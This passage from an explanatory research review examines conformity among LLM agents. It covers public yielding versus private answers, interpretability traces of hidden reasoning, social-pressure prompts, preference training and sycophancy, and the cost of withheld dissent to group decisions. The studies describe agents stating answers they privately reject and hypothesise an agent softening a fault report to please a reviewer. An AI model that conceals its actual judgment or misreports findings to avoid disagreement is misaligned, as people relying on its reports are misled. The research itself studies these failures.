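The control conditions support this reading. When Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues gave agents no reason to please, the agents publicly contradicted their own private answers in 2.8 per cent of turns. In Huang and colleagues' discussions, where nothing rewarded agreement, agents with the right private answer endorsed the false one 2.3 per cent of the time. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but in both studies public compliance was rare when agents had no incentive to agree.

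Whether agents must state a position publicly also matters. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues required a label at every turn, so an agent could not stay silent about a position it had come to accept. Huang and colleagues let agents ask questions or change the subject. Requiring a public answer in their experiment might turn much of the hidden infection into open endorsement.

Huang and colleagues compare their result with research on people, in which majorities mainly win public agreement and minorities change private judgments more than public behaviour. The three advocates among ten agents were a minority, and the outcome was similar, but this does not show that the cause was the same. An agent might ignore a claim in public simply because the conversation has moved on.

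### A private answer is still an answer to a prompt

A model may respond to a promise of confidentiality by writing what people typically say off the record. Human interviews, memoirs and novels contain many officials who support a decision in the meeting and condemn it afterwards. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues accept this limitation and treat the off-the-record reply as a second output to compare with the first. They explicitly deny that it gives privileged access to what a model believes.

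Huang and colleagues told agents to draw on the discussion when answering, so an agent might have answered "Orchies" to summarise what the others had said rather than give its own answer. To check this, the researchers returned to the saved transcripts and asked for the answer "you yourself believe is correct". Of the false answers, 86.4 per cent stayed false and 9.1 per cent became true. In the sample they used, the overall share of false answers at the end of the discussion fell from 58.8 to 53.1 per cent.

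They also asked agents which answer the group had chosen. In 13.7 per cent of cases, an agent said the group had chosen the false answer while giving the true one as its own, so agents could tell the two questions apart. They then relabelled each agent's own earlier messages as somebody else's, to test whether agents were just staying consistent with what they had said. The share of false answers barely changed, at 53.9 per cent.

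These checks make it unlikely that the average result was due to one poorly chosen phrase. But Gemma 4's rate fell from 69.8 to 54.8 per cent when it was asked for its own view, while Mistral Small's barely changed, from 66.4 to 66.9 per cent. Testing only the original wording would therefore have missed most of the difference between these two models.

But a consistent answer may not last, since an agent that says Orchies after 16 rounds would presumably say Amsterdam again in a fresh conversation. The private answer indicates what the agent would tell an outsider while the discussion is still in its context. That is enough to predict how it would vote in a secret ballot at the end of the meeting, whether or not the agent believes anything.

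### Looking for an unspoken step inside the model

Ni and Zou instead examined a model's internal activity as it gave in to its peers. They used facts that take two steps to work out, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The model has to get from the church to Spain, and from Spain to Madrid. Scripted peers all say "Rome". Nobody writes "Spain", so if the model answers "Rome" while its internal activity points to Spain, it must have worked out that step itself.

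A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates such a list into words so that researchers can detect a word the model hasn't said. The lens estimates how a small change in the numbers would affect the words the model might produce, now or later, and averages that effect over a thousand texts. It then ranks the whole vocabulary by how disposed the model is to say each word. An older tool, the logit lens, is less useful for earlier layers because it assumes that the middle layers use the same code as the last one.

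Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which the hidden step clearly affects the answer. Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens showed "spider" partway through. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

Ni and Zou applied the lens just before the agent gave its second answer. They checked whether the word for its original middle step, such as "Spain", was among the top 100 in a vocabulary of at least 128,000 entries. From how often this happened, they subtracted how often the word for an unrelated place was in the top 100, and they averaged the result over layers chosen beforehand. A score of 0 means the original step was no more detectable than an unrelated place, and a score of 1 means the original step was always in the top 100 and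 the unrelated place never was.

These are the scores for agents that had given in to three peers:

| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens, agent's first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, many agents that stated the peers' answer still represented the step that led to their own. When the earlier answer in the transcript ("Madrid") was hidden, this trace was present in all four models, and was clear even in Llama, where it had been negligible in the main test. This suggests the agents were not just inferring the step from that earlier answer, although hiding it also changed how often they yielded.

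The Sagrada Familia example is not typical. In three of the models, no agent gave in on a capital-city question. Agents mostly gave in on facts such as a person's country of birth, where the hidden step was the city. Qwen3.5-4B's high score comes from only 54 cases, because that model rarely gave in when it could see its first answer.

Ni and Zou found that giving in weakened the trace, compared with a version of the same questions in which the peers had agreed with the agent. Qwen3.5-4B kept 89 per cent of its score after giving in, Qwen3.6-27B kept 52 per cent, Gemma 28 per cent and Llama 6 per cent. Agents that gave in also showed some trace of the place behind the peers' answer, so the original step was not necessarily the only candidate.

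Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the hidden step in agents that had given in, to test whether the model could still use it. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when they strengthened an unrelated place. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19 and 9 per cent, close enough that the difference is uncertain. The intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou picked the most effective strength after seeing the results, so the 41 per cent figure is probably somewhat too high.

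### Tests that failed

Ni and Zou had first tried a simpler method. They gave agents multiple-choice questions and looked inside the model for the letter of the original answer. That letter came first in only about 6 per cent of agents that had given in. In a check, a coordinator dictated the letter that the agent had to report, whatever its own answer, and the agent's own letter came first in none of 1,000 cases. The method could not detect a disagreement that was known to exist, so the 6 per cent figure cannot show whether the other agents were sincerely persuaded.

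The researchers planned to extend the study to facts whose hidden step was a person, but the extension failed their preliminary checks and they never ran it. They also predicted that the trace would be stronger if the model had already answered once, even with that answer hidden. This held only for Gemma.

The size of the main effect depends on how many top-ranked words are counted. Ni and Zou planned to count only the top 10, but no layer qualified in their preliminary data, so they raised the limit to 100 before the main tests. With a limit of 10, Qwen3.5-4B's score falls to 0.12 and the others' to zero, so the trace is often faint. It is still real, because the original step ranked above the unrelated place in all four models when they compared rankings without any limit.

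### Why a trace of the right step is not a belief

An agent can represent Spain and still sincerely get the capital wrong, because working out which country the question refers to is part of reading it. Ni and Zou say that their readout does not show what an agent believes, though they suggest that the two Qwen models look like cases of public compliance without private acceptance. The intervention gives that interpretation some support in Qwen3.5-4B, because it suggests that the link from the hidden step to the original answer still worked.

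Their own control makes the reading harder to defend. In preliminary tests, a coordinator ordered every agent to state the wrong answer regardless of what it believed, and nearly all obeyed. This is a clear case of public compliance, yet the score for the original step was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and between 0.00 and 0.04 in the other three models, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when the agents answered alone. An agent that already knows what to say apparently has little need to work out the answer. A low score is therefore not evidence of persuasion, and a high score may mean only that the model was still processing the question when it gave in.

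Ni and Zou did not ask these agents for a private answer, so it is unknown whether those with a strong trace would have said "Madrid" away from the group. Huang and colleagues' agents had once known the right answer too, and many of them gave the false one even in private. Measuring the trace and asking in private could therefore easily give different results for the same agent.

Counting agents' internal answers instead of their stated ones rarely improved a group's decisions, which suggests that the internal readout is not an agent's better judgment. Ni and Zou tested this in live discussions among three copies of each model, using the lens to see which of the proposed answers each agent represented most strongly. After one round, the most common stated answer was correct between 71 and 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and the most common internal answer between 69 and 79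 per cent. The stated answers did slightly better in every model. The internal answers were ahead only in later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B, when the accuracy of its stated answers collapsed for reasons the researchers could not explain. Conformity was not the cause. Of 648 agents that had been right after the first round, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given in that round, and only 2 adopted a peer's answer.

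## Do agents yield to avoid social costs, and does training teach them to?

Several models yield more often when told that others will see their vote or that it will count in a review. These consequences exist only in the prompt, so the models may just be playing a role. Small models already yield to peers before they are trained on human preferences, often more than they do afterwards. This counts against the common explanation that models yield because preference training makes them agreeable.

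### Changing only the cost of disagreeing

To test for normative influence, an experimenter has to keep the evidence fixed and vary the social consequences of disagreeing. In the release-date example, the testing agent could be given the same log and the same three messages supporting 3 March in two versions of the prompt, one saying that the vote is secret and the other that the whole team will see who voted for what. If the agent votes for 3 March more often in the open version, informational influence is a poor explanation for the difference, because who sees a vote has no bearing on whether the upgrade works.

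Bito and colleagues ran such a test on six models, using a question with no right answer, whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room. In the prompt, the model is in a meeting of 20 and privately prefers one fruit, but the people it asked informally all prefer the other. The model then votes. The conformity rate is the share of votes for the fruit the others prefer over 120 runs, averaged over versions with the fruits swapped.

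The main comparison changed one sentence to make the ballot either secret or named, with each named vote "recorded and visible to all other group members". Two further comparisons kept the named ballot. In one, Bito and colleagues told the model that the vote would or would not count in its performance review. In the other, they described the people it had asked either as regular teammates or as temporary collaborators it would not work with again. To measure informational influence as well, they told the model that these people had or had not seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting.

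The table shows how conformity changed in each comparison:

| Model | Named ballot | Counts in review | Regular teammates | Peers have seen the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| GPT-4o mini | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Gemini 2.5 | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| GPT-5.1 | Almost no change | Much higher | Higher | Higher |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Higher, to 100% | Higher | No clear rise | Higher |
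| Llama-3.1-8B | No rise | No rise | No rise | No rise |

A named ballot was therefore enough by itself to affect four models. GPT-5.1 responded only when the prompt also added a review or a continuing relationship. Bito and colleagues plot the rates but give only one value, 100 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, so the directions of the effects are clearer than their sizes.

Llama-3.1-70B's result also shows a weakness in the design. This model already voted with the others every time under a plain named ballot, so mentioning a review could not raise its conformity. The difference in the review comparison must come from the other version, where telling the model that its vote would not count lowered conformity. Each comparison is between a version with a social cost and one with a reassurance, so without a neutral version it is hard to tell which of them changed the votes.

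Of these comparisons, the named ballot best holds the information fixed. Regular teammates might know the group's tastes better than temporary collaborators do, so that comparison may change both how useful their opinions are and the social consequences of disagreeing with them.

The 120 runs are also weaker evidence than they sound. Bito and colleagues ran three of the six models at the setting that minimises randomness and the two Llama models close to it, so repeating a prompt to these five will usually produce the same answer. All the prompts they publish are about a banana, and more topics and wordings would be a better test than more repetitions. Giving way over a banana is harmless, and a model that does so when others are watching might still report something serious, such as 40 lost settings.

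In their study of in-context updating, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that hiding the answer from the user made little difference, perhaps because a model can rely on more than other people's preferences when it answers factual questions.

Bito and colleagues also tested whether models follow a speaker whom others have supported. They added a record of two earlier meetings in which one agent spoke first, others agreed with it and its proposal won. Four of the six models, all but GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B, then followed this agent's choice of fruit more often than that of a speaker not in the record. In another version, a different speaker wearing the same colour of shirt as the popular agent made the recommendation. This raised conformity in three models and lowered it in one, while the other two never conformed in either version.

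These results are weaker evidence of normative influence. Agents may agree with a speaker whose proposals keep winning because that speaker seems well informed, or they may simply be continuing the pattern of agreement already in the record.

### Comparing the two influences inside a model

Bito and colleagues then looked for a difference between normative and informational influence inside Llama-3.1-70B. They recorded the model's internal activity at each layer just before it voted, and subtracted the activity under the secret ballot from the activity under the named one. They did the same for peers who had and had not seen the room. This gave two lists of numbers for each layer, Δ(N) for the normative change and Δ(I) for the informational one, which they compared using cosine similarity:

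$$\cos(\Delta_N,\Delta_I)=\frac{\Delta_N\cdot\Delta_I}{\lVert\Delta_N\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_I\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It was below zero up to about layer 25 and rose sharply in the last five layers, where the model prepares its output. Bito and colleagues suggest that different internal mechanisms may lead to the same vote, and say their analysis is ongoing.

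A simpler explanation is the wording, since one pair of prompts differs in a sentence about ballots and the other in a sentence about walls and lighting. Early layers would probably respond to that difference whatever its social meaning. A useful control would compare two differently worded statements of social cost. If their effects were more similar to each other than either was to the effect of the sentence about the room, the case for a separate normative mechanism would be much stronger.

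### Is the model playing a part?

A model told that its vote will count in a performance review may write what an employee in that position would do, even though the vote has no consequences for it. Nobody reviews its performance after the fruit vote, its future colleagues never appear, and the people it supposedly asked cannot thank it for agreeing or exclude it for objecting.

Anagnou and Salge (*In Search of Machine Normativity*, 2026) count a shared pattern of behaviour as socially maintained only if (1) agents can affect one another, (2) they act as if something is at stake for them, and (3) others can reward or punish them by changing that stake. They apply these conditions to Zhu and colleagues' conformity experiment, where the peers are "lines of text that cannot respond". The first and third conditions fail there, and they fail in the fruit vote for the same reason.

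Anagnou and Salge nevertheless think that models can meet the second condition. They propose that models have "emulated stakes", meaning that a model acts as though agreement matters to it because it learned from human text, whether or not it has any motive. They read the fruit experiment as evidence that this stake is partly social, because the votes changed with how others were likely to react. The prompt partly supports their reading because it mentions a review but doesn't link agreeing to a good one, so the model has to make that link itself. But a model playing an employee would make the same link, so the result does not count against role-play.

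Researchers could test whether an agent responds to how others treat it by giving it live peers whose actions have real consequences. Suppose the testing agent's colleagues could vote after each decision to cut its speaking turns in the next one. The program would carry out the votes in half the groups and ignore them in the other half. If agents raised fewer objections only in groups where objecting had lost them turns, their caution would depend on the consequences themselves and not just on being told about them.

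Anagnou and Salge propose two checks for such groups. The first removes the agents' power to reward or punish each other, to see whether the conformity disappears. The second starts many groups under similar conditions. If some settle into open argument and others into polite agreement, the groups are forming their own norms. If all settle into the same behaviour, something else has determined the outcome, such as a bias built into the model. Both checks have to measure what agents do, since an agent may apologise for objecting and then object again.

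Some live experiments include sanctions. Anagnou and Salge describe a game in which agents decide how much to donate to each other, and the better-scoring half survive into the next generation. When agents could spend resources to punish others, those running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources. The prompt told agents to maximise their final holdings, so the game shows that agents can respond to sanctions when told to care about a score. It does not show what they would try to avoid without that instruction.

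Even a sanction that is actually imposed, such as losing a speaking turn, reaches a language model as text, so a sceptic could say that the model is playing someone who has been sanctioned. This may not matter to people who rely on the group's decision. If a company tells an agent that it is a junior tester whose manager will review its work, the agent may soften its report of a fault because it is playing that role, and the company still releases the faulty product.

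The remedy for deference depends on its cause. If the role description produces the deference, rewriting the role should remove it, and agents without such a role should show little of it. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' agents fit this pattern, since they rarely contradicted their private answers until the prompt gave them a reason to please. Deference learned in training would be more likely to persist when the role changes.

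### How preference training could make models agreeable

Developers first train a base model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. They then usually fine-tune it on example responses and train it on preferences, using pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make these comparisons, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the model may learn to agree.

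Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of reply *y* to prompt *x* becomes

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where π(base) is the probability before this training, *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30 per cent of the time, and β is 1. If every agreeing reply earns one point more than every correction, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 2.7, and the model now agrees 54 per cent of the time. If corrections earn one point more, agreement falls to 14 per cent. The same training can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on which replies earn more. A model that almost never agreed beforehand gives the training little to amplify.

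Shapira and colleagues compared the rewards for agreeing with a user and for giving the correct answer, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 replies of each kind and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies to choose from. On the remaining prompts, the same selection made sycophancy less common.

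This explains how preference training could teach a model to agree with users, but the prompts contained no peers. The habit of agreeing might carry over to groups, especially when the program passes peers' messages to the model as user messages.

Even for sycophancy toward users, researchers who measure the same models after each stage of training disagree about which stage matters most. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that sycophancy rose between the base and final versions of three open model families, and that fine-tuning on examples generally caused the largest increase. But on one measure in the OLMo 3 family, the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, added 11.7 percentage points, compared with 8.0 from fine-tuning and 2.2 from preference training. By contrast, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026)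 found that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training and then stayed level. The two studies define sycophancy differently, so both results could be right.

Even the second result does not show that people rewarded flattery. Most of OLMo 3's preference data pairs a reply from a large model, marked as better, with one from a much smaller model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) could not trace the rise in sycophancy to visibly sycophantic replies in these data, and filtering out 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly. One explanation, from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data*, is that the trained model's sycophancy depends on how sycophantic the large model is compared with the small one, even when the training examples are about something else.

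Different kinds of yielding may also have different origins. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which a model began following answers suggested in the prompt early in its base training. It also cites evidence that base models seldom abandon a correct answer when someone merely challenges it, while models that have gone through later stages of training do so more often. The experiments on groups more closely resemble the research on suggested answers, because scripted peers normally state a particular wrong answer.

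### What models do before preference training

Kumarappan and Mujoo directly tested whether preference training makes models yield to peers. They compared base models from four families with their "Instruct" versions, which developers had fine-tuned on examples and then trained with RLHF. They used questions that a model answered correctly alone with a probability above 80 per cent, then had three scripted peers back the same wrong answer.

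They call the rate of giving in "yield". To measure it, they ended the prompt partway through a sentence stating the answer, and checked whether the model's internal activity was closer to its usual pattern for the wrong answer or for the right one. The figures are therefore a stand-in for written answers:

| Model family | Named peers: base | Instruct | Unnamed peers: base | Instruct | Peers' text labelled as the model's own: base | Instruct |
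|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% | 75.8% | 90.6% | 81.0% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2% | 87.2% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5% | 15.2% | 50.0% | 24.6% | 56.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8% | 8.3% | 7.6% | 10.7% | 92.1% | 43.2% |

Each model in this table answered its own set of questions. On questions that both versions of a model could answer correctly, the base version yielded at least as often as the further-trained version in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were in Mistral. Training after the base stage usually lowered the rate of yielding or left it about the same, but it considerably raised Mistral's rate with named peers.

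The Instruct models had also gone through fine-tuning, so preference training alone may have had a different effect. For example, fine-tuning could have lowered the rate sharply, and preference training could then have raised it partway. Separating the two effects would require testing each model between the stages, as the studies of sycophancy towards users did.

The result does agree with Zhu and colleagues' finding that instruction-trained models conform less than base models. Anagnou and Salge point out that conformity in that study dropped a lot for Gemma-2 and Llama-3 but only a little for Mistral and Qwen2, whose base models already conformed little. They take this as a sign that models pick up the tendency to conform from human text.

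However, a base model's yielding is hard to call deference, because the model has learned to continue text, and a passage in which three sources give answer B will often continue with B. A further test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raises the same doubt. The model yielded in 64.0 per cent of cases when the prompt mentioned no peers and simply stated that the wrong option was correct, compared with 75.8 per cent when three named peers gave arguments for it. This result is similar to Hu and Qu's speaker-free floor.

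The peers in Kumarappan and Mujoo's study also did not penalize disagreement, so the comparison is evidence about where in training models learn to follow stated answers, but offers little evidence about where they might learn to avoid social costs. The fruit experiment included social costs but used only models that had been through the later stages of training. Anagnou and Salge recommend comparing base and fine-tuned versions of a model in groups whose members can reward or punish each other.

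### Unanimity, message labels and the middle layers

The label on the peers' messages affected how many wrong peers it took to make the model yield. Kumarappan and Mujoo gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct four peers and varied how many argued for the wrong answer, while the rest argued for the right one. When the peers' text appeared in the user's message, yield was 12.75 per cent with three wrong peers and 80.25 per cent with four. With three wrong peers, yield was 60.25 per cent when the same text appeared as the model's own earlier messages and 76.75 per cent when it appeared as a tool result. In groups of five and six, the model yielded on most questions only to a unanimous group when the text was in the user's message, but a large enough majority was sufficient under the other two labels.

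The line summarising the peers' views also had a large effect. Three unnamed arguments alone produced a yield of 35.75 per cent, and adding that all three agreed raised it to 81.0 per cent. Yield was higher when the line claimed that "3 out of 3" sources agreed (82.25 per cent) than when it claimed "100 out of 100" (64.75 per cent). Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that the model responds to whether the claim fits the three arguments it can see. When the named peers gave deliberately weak reasons, yield fell from 75.75 to 30.25 per cent.

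To find where inside the model it switches to the wrong answer, Kumarappan and Mujoo copied its internal state just before it answered from a run without peers into a run with them, one layer at a time. Copying at layers 10 to 12, out of 32, made no difference. It began to help at layer 14, and from layer 18 onwards it restored about 97 per cent of the probability that the right answer had lost. The peers' text therefore changes the answer mainly between layers 14 and 18, and it does so through attention. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave nearly the same result.

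Knowing which layers are involved does not explain why the model yields. On calculation questions, a lone user's assertion acted through the same layers, so they may simply be where the model processes any answer stated in the prompt, whoever states it.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also argue that peers suppress the model's ordinary reasoning rather than activate a special mechanism for sycophancy. On 50 questions, they identified the 100 internal features that the peers had changed most and reset them to their usual values. The probability of the peers' answer fell by 21.9 points, and most of the benefit came from features that the peers had weakened. But the probability of the right answer rose by only 3.5 points and the rest went to other wrong answers, so the reset restored little of the model's reasoning.

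### The effect of one correct dissenter

A single correct peer greatly reduced yielding under every label. With three peers in the user's message, changing one to argue for the right answer cut yield from 75.75 to 5.25 per cent. Yield fell from 97.75 to 24.5 per cent when the text appeared as the model's own messages, and from 97.75 to 44.25 per cent when it appeared as a tool result. In the user's message, a peer that only said it disagreed and named the right answer, without giving an argument, still cut yield to 13.25 per cent.

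Instructions were less dependable. Telling the model to be sceptical of claims about what other models had said reduced yield to 10.75 per cent against the three named peers, but only from 64.0 to 50.25 per cent when the wrong answer was stated with no peers.

The benefit of a dissenter may be smaller in other models. Across Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models, a correct dissenter cut switching on MMLU by only about a third. A mistaken dissenter did little harm in Kumarappan and Mujoo's tests. With one wrong peer against three correct ones, yield stayed below 13 per cent when the peers' text appeared in the user's message and was 0.25 per cent when it appeared as the model's own messages. But the researchers could always supply a correct dissenter because they knew the answers, whereas in a live group an agent that has the right answer must choose to state it.

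## What does unspoken disagreement do to the group's decision?

When agents with the right answer keep it to themselves, a wrong majority can survive a discussion that might have corrected it. It is less clear how often this happens. When researchers replaced agents' public answers with their private ones, only one of four models made better decisions, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. Groups in live debates lose correct answers but also fix wrong ones, and researchers who count these changes rarely ask for private answers as well.

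### When a correct minority can grow

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, by Mansuri and colleagues, starts from a mathematical model of a group choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Each simulated agent has a private answer and a public one. In every round, it sees some of its peers' public answers and finds the majority answer among them. If that matches its private answer, it states that answer. If not, it states the majority answer with probability *c*, the withholding rate, and its private answer the rest of the time.

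Private answers can then change in two ways. An agent that withheld its answer adopts the majority's as its own with probability *a*, the internalisation rate. An agent that stated its own answer reconsiders with probability ρ times the share of visible answers that disagree with it. If it reconsiders, it ends up right with probability *r*.

Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 agents are right, so that each of them faces a wrong majority, and that *a* is 0.5, ρ is 1 and *r* is 0.8. The table shows the average result of one round at two withholding rates:

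| | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct agents that withhold their answer | 3 | 7 |
| Of these, agents that adopt the wrong answer | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct agents that state their answer | 7 | 3 |
| Of these, agents that reconsider and end up wrong | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Wrong agents that reconsider and end up right | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Change in the number of correct agents | +2.7 | −1.7 |

The gain comes from the correct agents that speak. If each agent sees *q* peers, an average of *q* agents see each correct statement. For each of them it is one dissenting answer among *q*, so it makes them reconsider with probability ρ/*q*. Each statement therefore wins over ρ*r* agents, or 0.8 in this example. (The table ignores the one-round delay before peers react, which slows both changes but does not move the point where growth turns into decline.)

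Per correct agent, speaking wins over (1 − *c*)ρ*r* others and loses (1 − *c*)ρ(1 − *r*) speakers. The difference is (1 − *c*)γ, where γ = ρ(2*r* − 1) is the net correction rate. Withholding loses *ca*. The minority neither grows nor shrinks when the two balance:

$$(1-c)\,\gamma = c\,a \quad\Rightarrow\quad c^{*}=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}$$

In the example, γ is 0.6, so the threshold *c*\* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. A correct minority grows at a withholding rate of 0.3 and shrinks at 0.7.

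If agents never internalise what they say (*a* = 0), the threshold is 1, and a correct minority grows as long as anyone speaks. But with 90 per cent of dissent withheld and γ at 0.6, the minority grows by only about 6 per cent a round, which makes little difference in a three-round discussion. If reconsidering is no better than chance (*r* = 0.5), γ is 0 and a small minority cannot grow even when everyone speaks.

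In this model, silence mainly harms groups that start out wrong. If γ is positive, a group whose members all start with the right answer stays right at any withholding rate, because no agent has a dissenting view to withhold. Above the threshold, the result depends on how many agents were right at the start. The threshold also disappears if each agent sees only one peer, because a single correct statement is then the majority of what that agent sees.

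### A hiring panel with scattered evidence

To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues used a hidden-profile task, a design that Stasser and Titus introduced for human groups in 1985. The information everyone shares points to the wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what each member knows separately. The student president task that Pappu and colleagues gave their teams works the same way.

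Here, a panel of five copies of one model chooses between two job candidates. Every piece of evidence is a positive finding about one candidate, all findings count equally, and the better candidate is the one with more of them. These are the counts:

| Evidence | Better candidate | Weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared briefing | 1 | 3 |
| Briefing plus an ordinary member's notes | 3 | 4 |
| Briefing plus an informed member's notes | 5 | 4 |
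| Everything, with one informed member | 13 | 8 |

An ordinary member that counts correctly therefore starts with the wrong candidate, while an informed member starts with the right one. The researchers set the share of correct first answers in advance by putting between zero and three informed members on the panel. In each of three rounds, every agent names a candidate and may disclose one of its private findings, but it cannot add an argument.

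The researchers gave each of nine models 120 such tasks under three conditions. In one, they told the agents to be honest even when they contradicted everyone else. In another, they gave no extra instruction. In the third, they told the agents that the team valued agreement and would evaluate members on cohesion as well as correctness.

### Estimating the rates from logs

Mansuri and colleagues estimated each rate by comparing private and public answers from one round to the next. Suppose the testing agent in the release-date example privately favoured 17 March after the last round, while its three colleagues all named 3 March. The next round is an opportunity to dissent. If the agent now names 3 March in public, the round counts as withholding. If its private answer in that round is 3 March as well, the round also counts as internalisation.

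The researchers estimated γ as the rate at which agents whose peers disagreed with them switched from wrong to right, minus the rate at which they switched from right to wrong, adjusting for how many peers disagreed. Because rounds of the same task resemble each other, the researchers let the rates vary between tasks and calculated a range of plausible values for each. On artificial logs with known rates, the method correctly placed groups above or below the threshold unless they were close to it.

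The researchers normally get the private answer by asking a separate question. The reply that gives the public answer also includes a private one, but they discard it if the separate question gets an answer. When they took both answers from one reply, the private answer had often not yet moved to the majority's, so rounds that would have counted as internalisation counted only as withholding. The estimate of *c* was fairly stable, but the estimate of *a*, and therefore the threshold, depended on how they asked for the private answer.

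The term "withholding" is also too broad. It covers every agent that held a minority view in private and then stated the majority's answer, including those that changed their minds because of new evidence. If marketing discloses a contract penalty and the testing agent comes to favour 3 March publicly and privately, it has withheld nothing, but the method counts the round as withholding and internalisation. A high *c* with a high *a* may therefore come from agents that persuade each other and have no unspoken disagreement.

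### Instructions, forced silence and forced honesty

The honesty instruction lowered withholding and the cohesion instruction raised it. Mansuri and colleagues measured the gain from discussion as the accuracy of the final majority minus that of the majority before discussion. The gain was smaller in groups whose withholding rate was further above their own threshold. This pattern held when they estimated the rates on half of the tasks and the gain on the other half.

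The same pattern appeared on two of three further benchmarks. On the third, MuSiQue, which asks multi-step questions with free-text answers, agents that faced dissent went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The threshold was therefore zero, and the model predicts that no group with a wrong majority recovers. Groups still gained slightly from discussion, partly because wrong answers were spread over many wordings and so seldom formed a majority, and partly because evidence stayed visible once an agent had disclosed it.

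Agents also withheld less when their private evidence was more decisive. They withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out one option, and most on a medical benchmark where most private clues are neutral and even the crucial one is weak compared with the shared case description. The testing agent's log is more like the HiddenBench clues, so on this evidence a real agent in its position might be fairly likely to speak up.

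To test whether withholding disagreement causes poor decisions or is only correlated with them, the researchers changed agents' public answers in an experiment with four models. They predicted the outcomes before running it. In one version, the program replaced each agent's public answer with its private one. In another, it replaced the public answer with the visible majority's.

Forcing agents to repeat the majority nearly removed the gain from discussion. This was almost inevitable, because agents that all repeat the last round's majority can change the group's answer only when there is a tie. Forcing agents to be honest is a more informative test. It increased the gain for GPT-4o mini, whose public and private answers had differed, but had little effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Ling 3.0 Flash, whose answers had already matched. In these three models, then, disagreement that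 agents admitted only in private did not hold the group back.

### Why switching off reasoning helped

In the same task, Mansuri and colleagues compared six models with reasoning on and off (for Gemini 3.8 Flash, "off" was the lowest setting available). For all six, net correction and the group's gain from discussion were higher with reasoning off. Without reasoning, private answers moved to the majority's answer less often or about as often, and withholding did not change consistently.

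One cause is that reasoning models tended to share findings that supported their own answer, so the panel often lacked the evidence it needed. GPT-4o mini shared more of the decisive findings but used them less well. Since panels almost never chose correctly without enough shared evidence, their accuracy was roughly the fraction of rounds with enough shared evidence multiplied by how often they chose correctly in those rounds.

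The researchers describe reasoning agents as internalising the majority's answer, but the agents could also reach that answer by counting the evidence correctly. An informed member starts with five findings for the better candidate and four for the weaker one. If two colleagues each disclose a new finding for the weaker candidate, the count becomes five against six, and a member that adds correctly will switch to the wrong candidate. The logs fit this explanation because the visible evidence favoured the majority's answer in most of the reasoning models' "withholding" rounds. If so, the failure lies in which evidence members share, and telling them to speak their minds would not fix it.

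The model's largest simplification is that it tracks answers but not evidence. When the researchers simulated discussions using the estimated rates, the simulation underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. Real groups recovered when members shared private evidence, which the model doesn't represent.

Another assumption is that agents reconsider in proportion to the dissent they see, but this held in only a minority of the settings tested. GPT-4o mini's private answers changed whether or not any dissent was visible. The researchers therefore treat γ as a description of how answers moved, not as the effect of hearing dissent. The experiments were also limited to three rounds of discussion, and each group consisted of copies of one model that could all see each other.

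### What agents lose in live debates

In most debate experiments, agents exchange full arguments but give no private answers. The results show what happens to a group when its members change their stated answers, whatever the reason.

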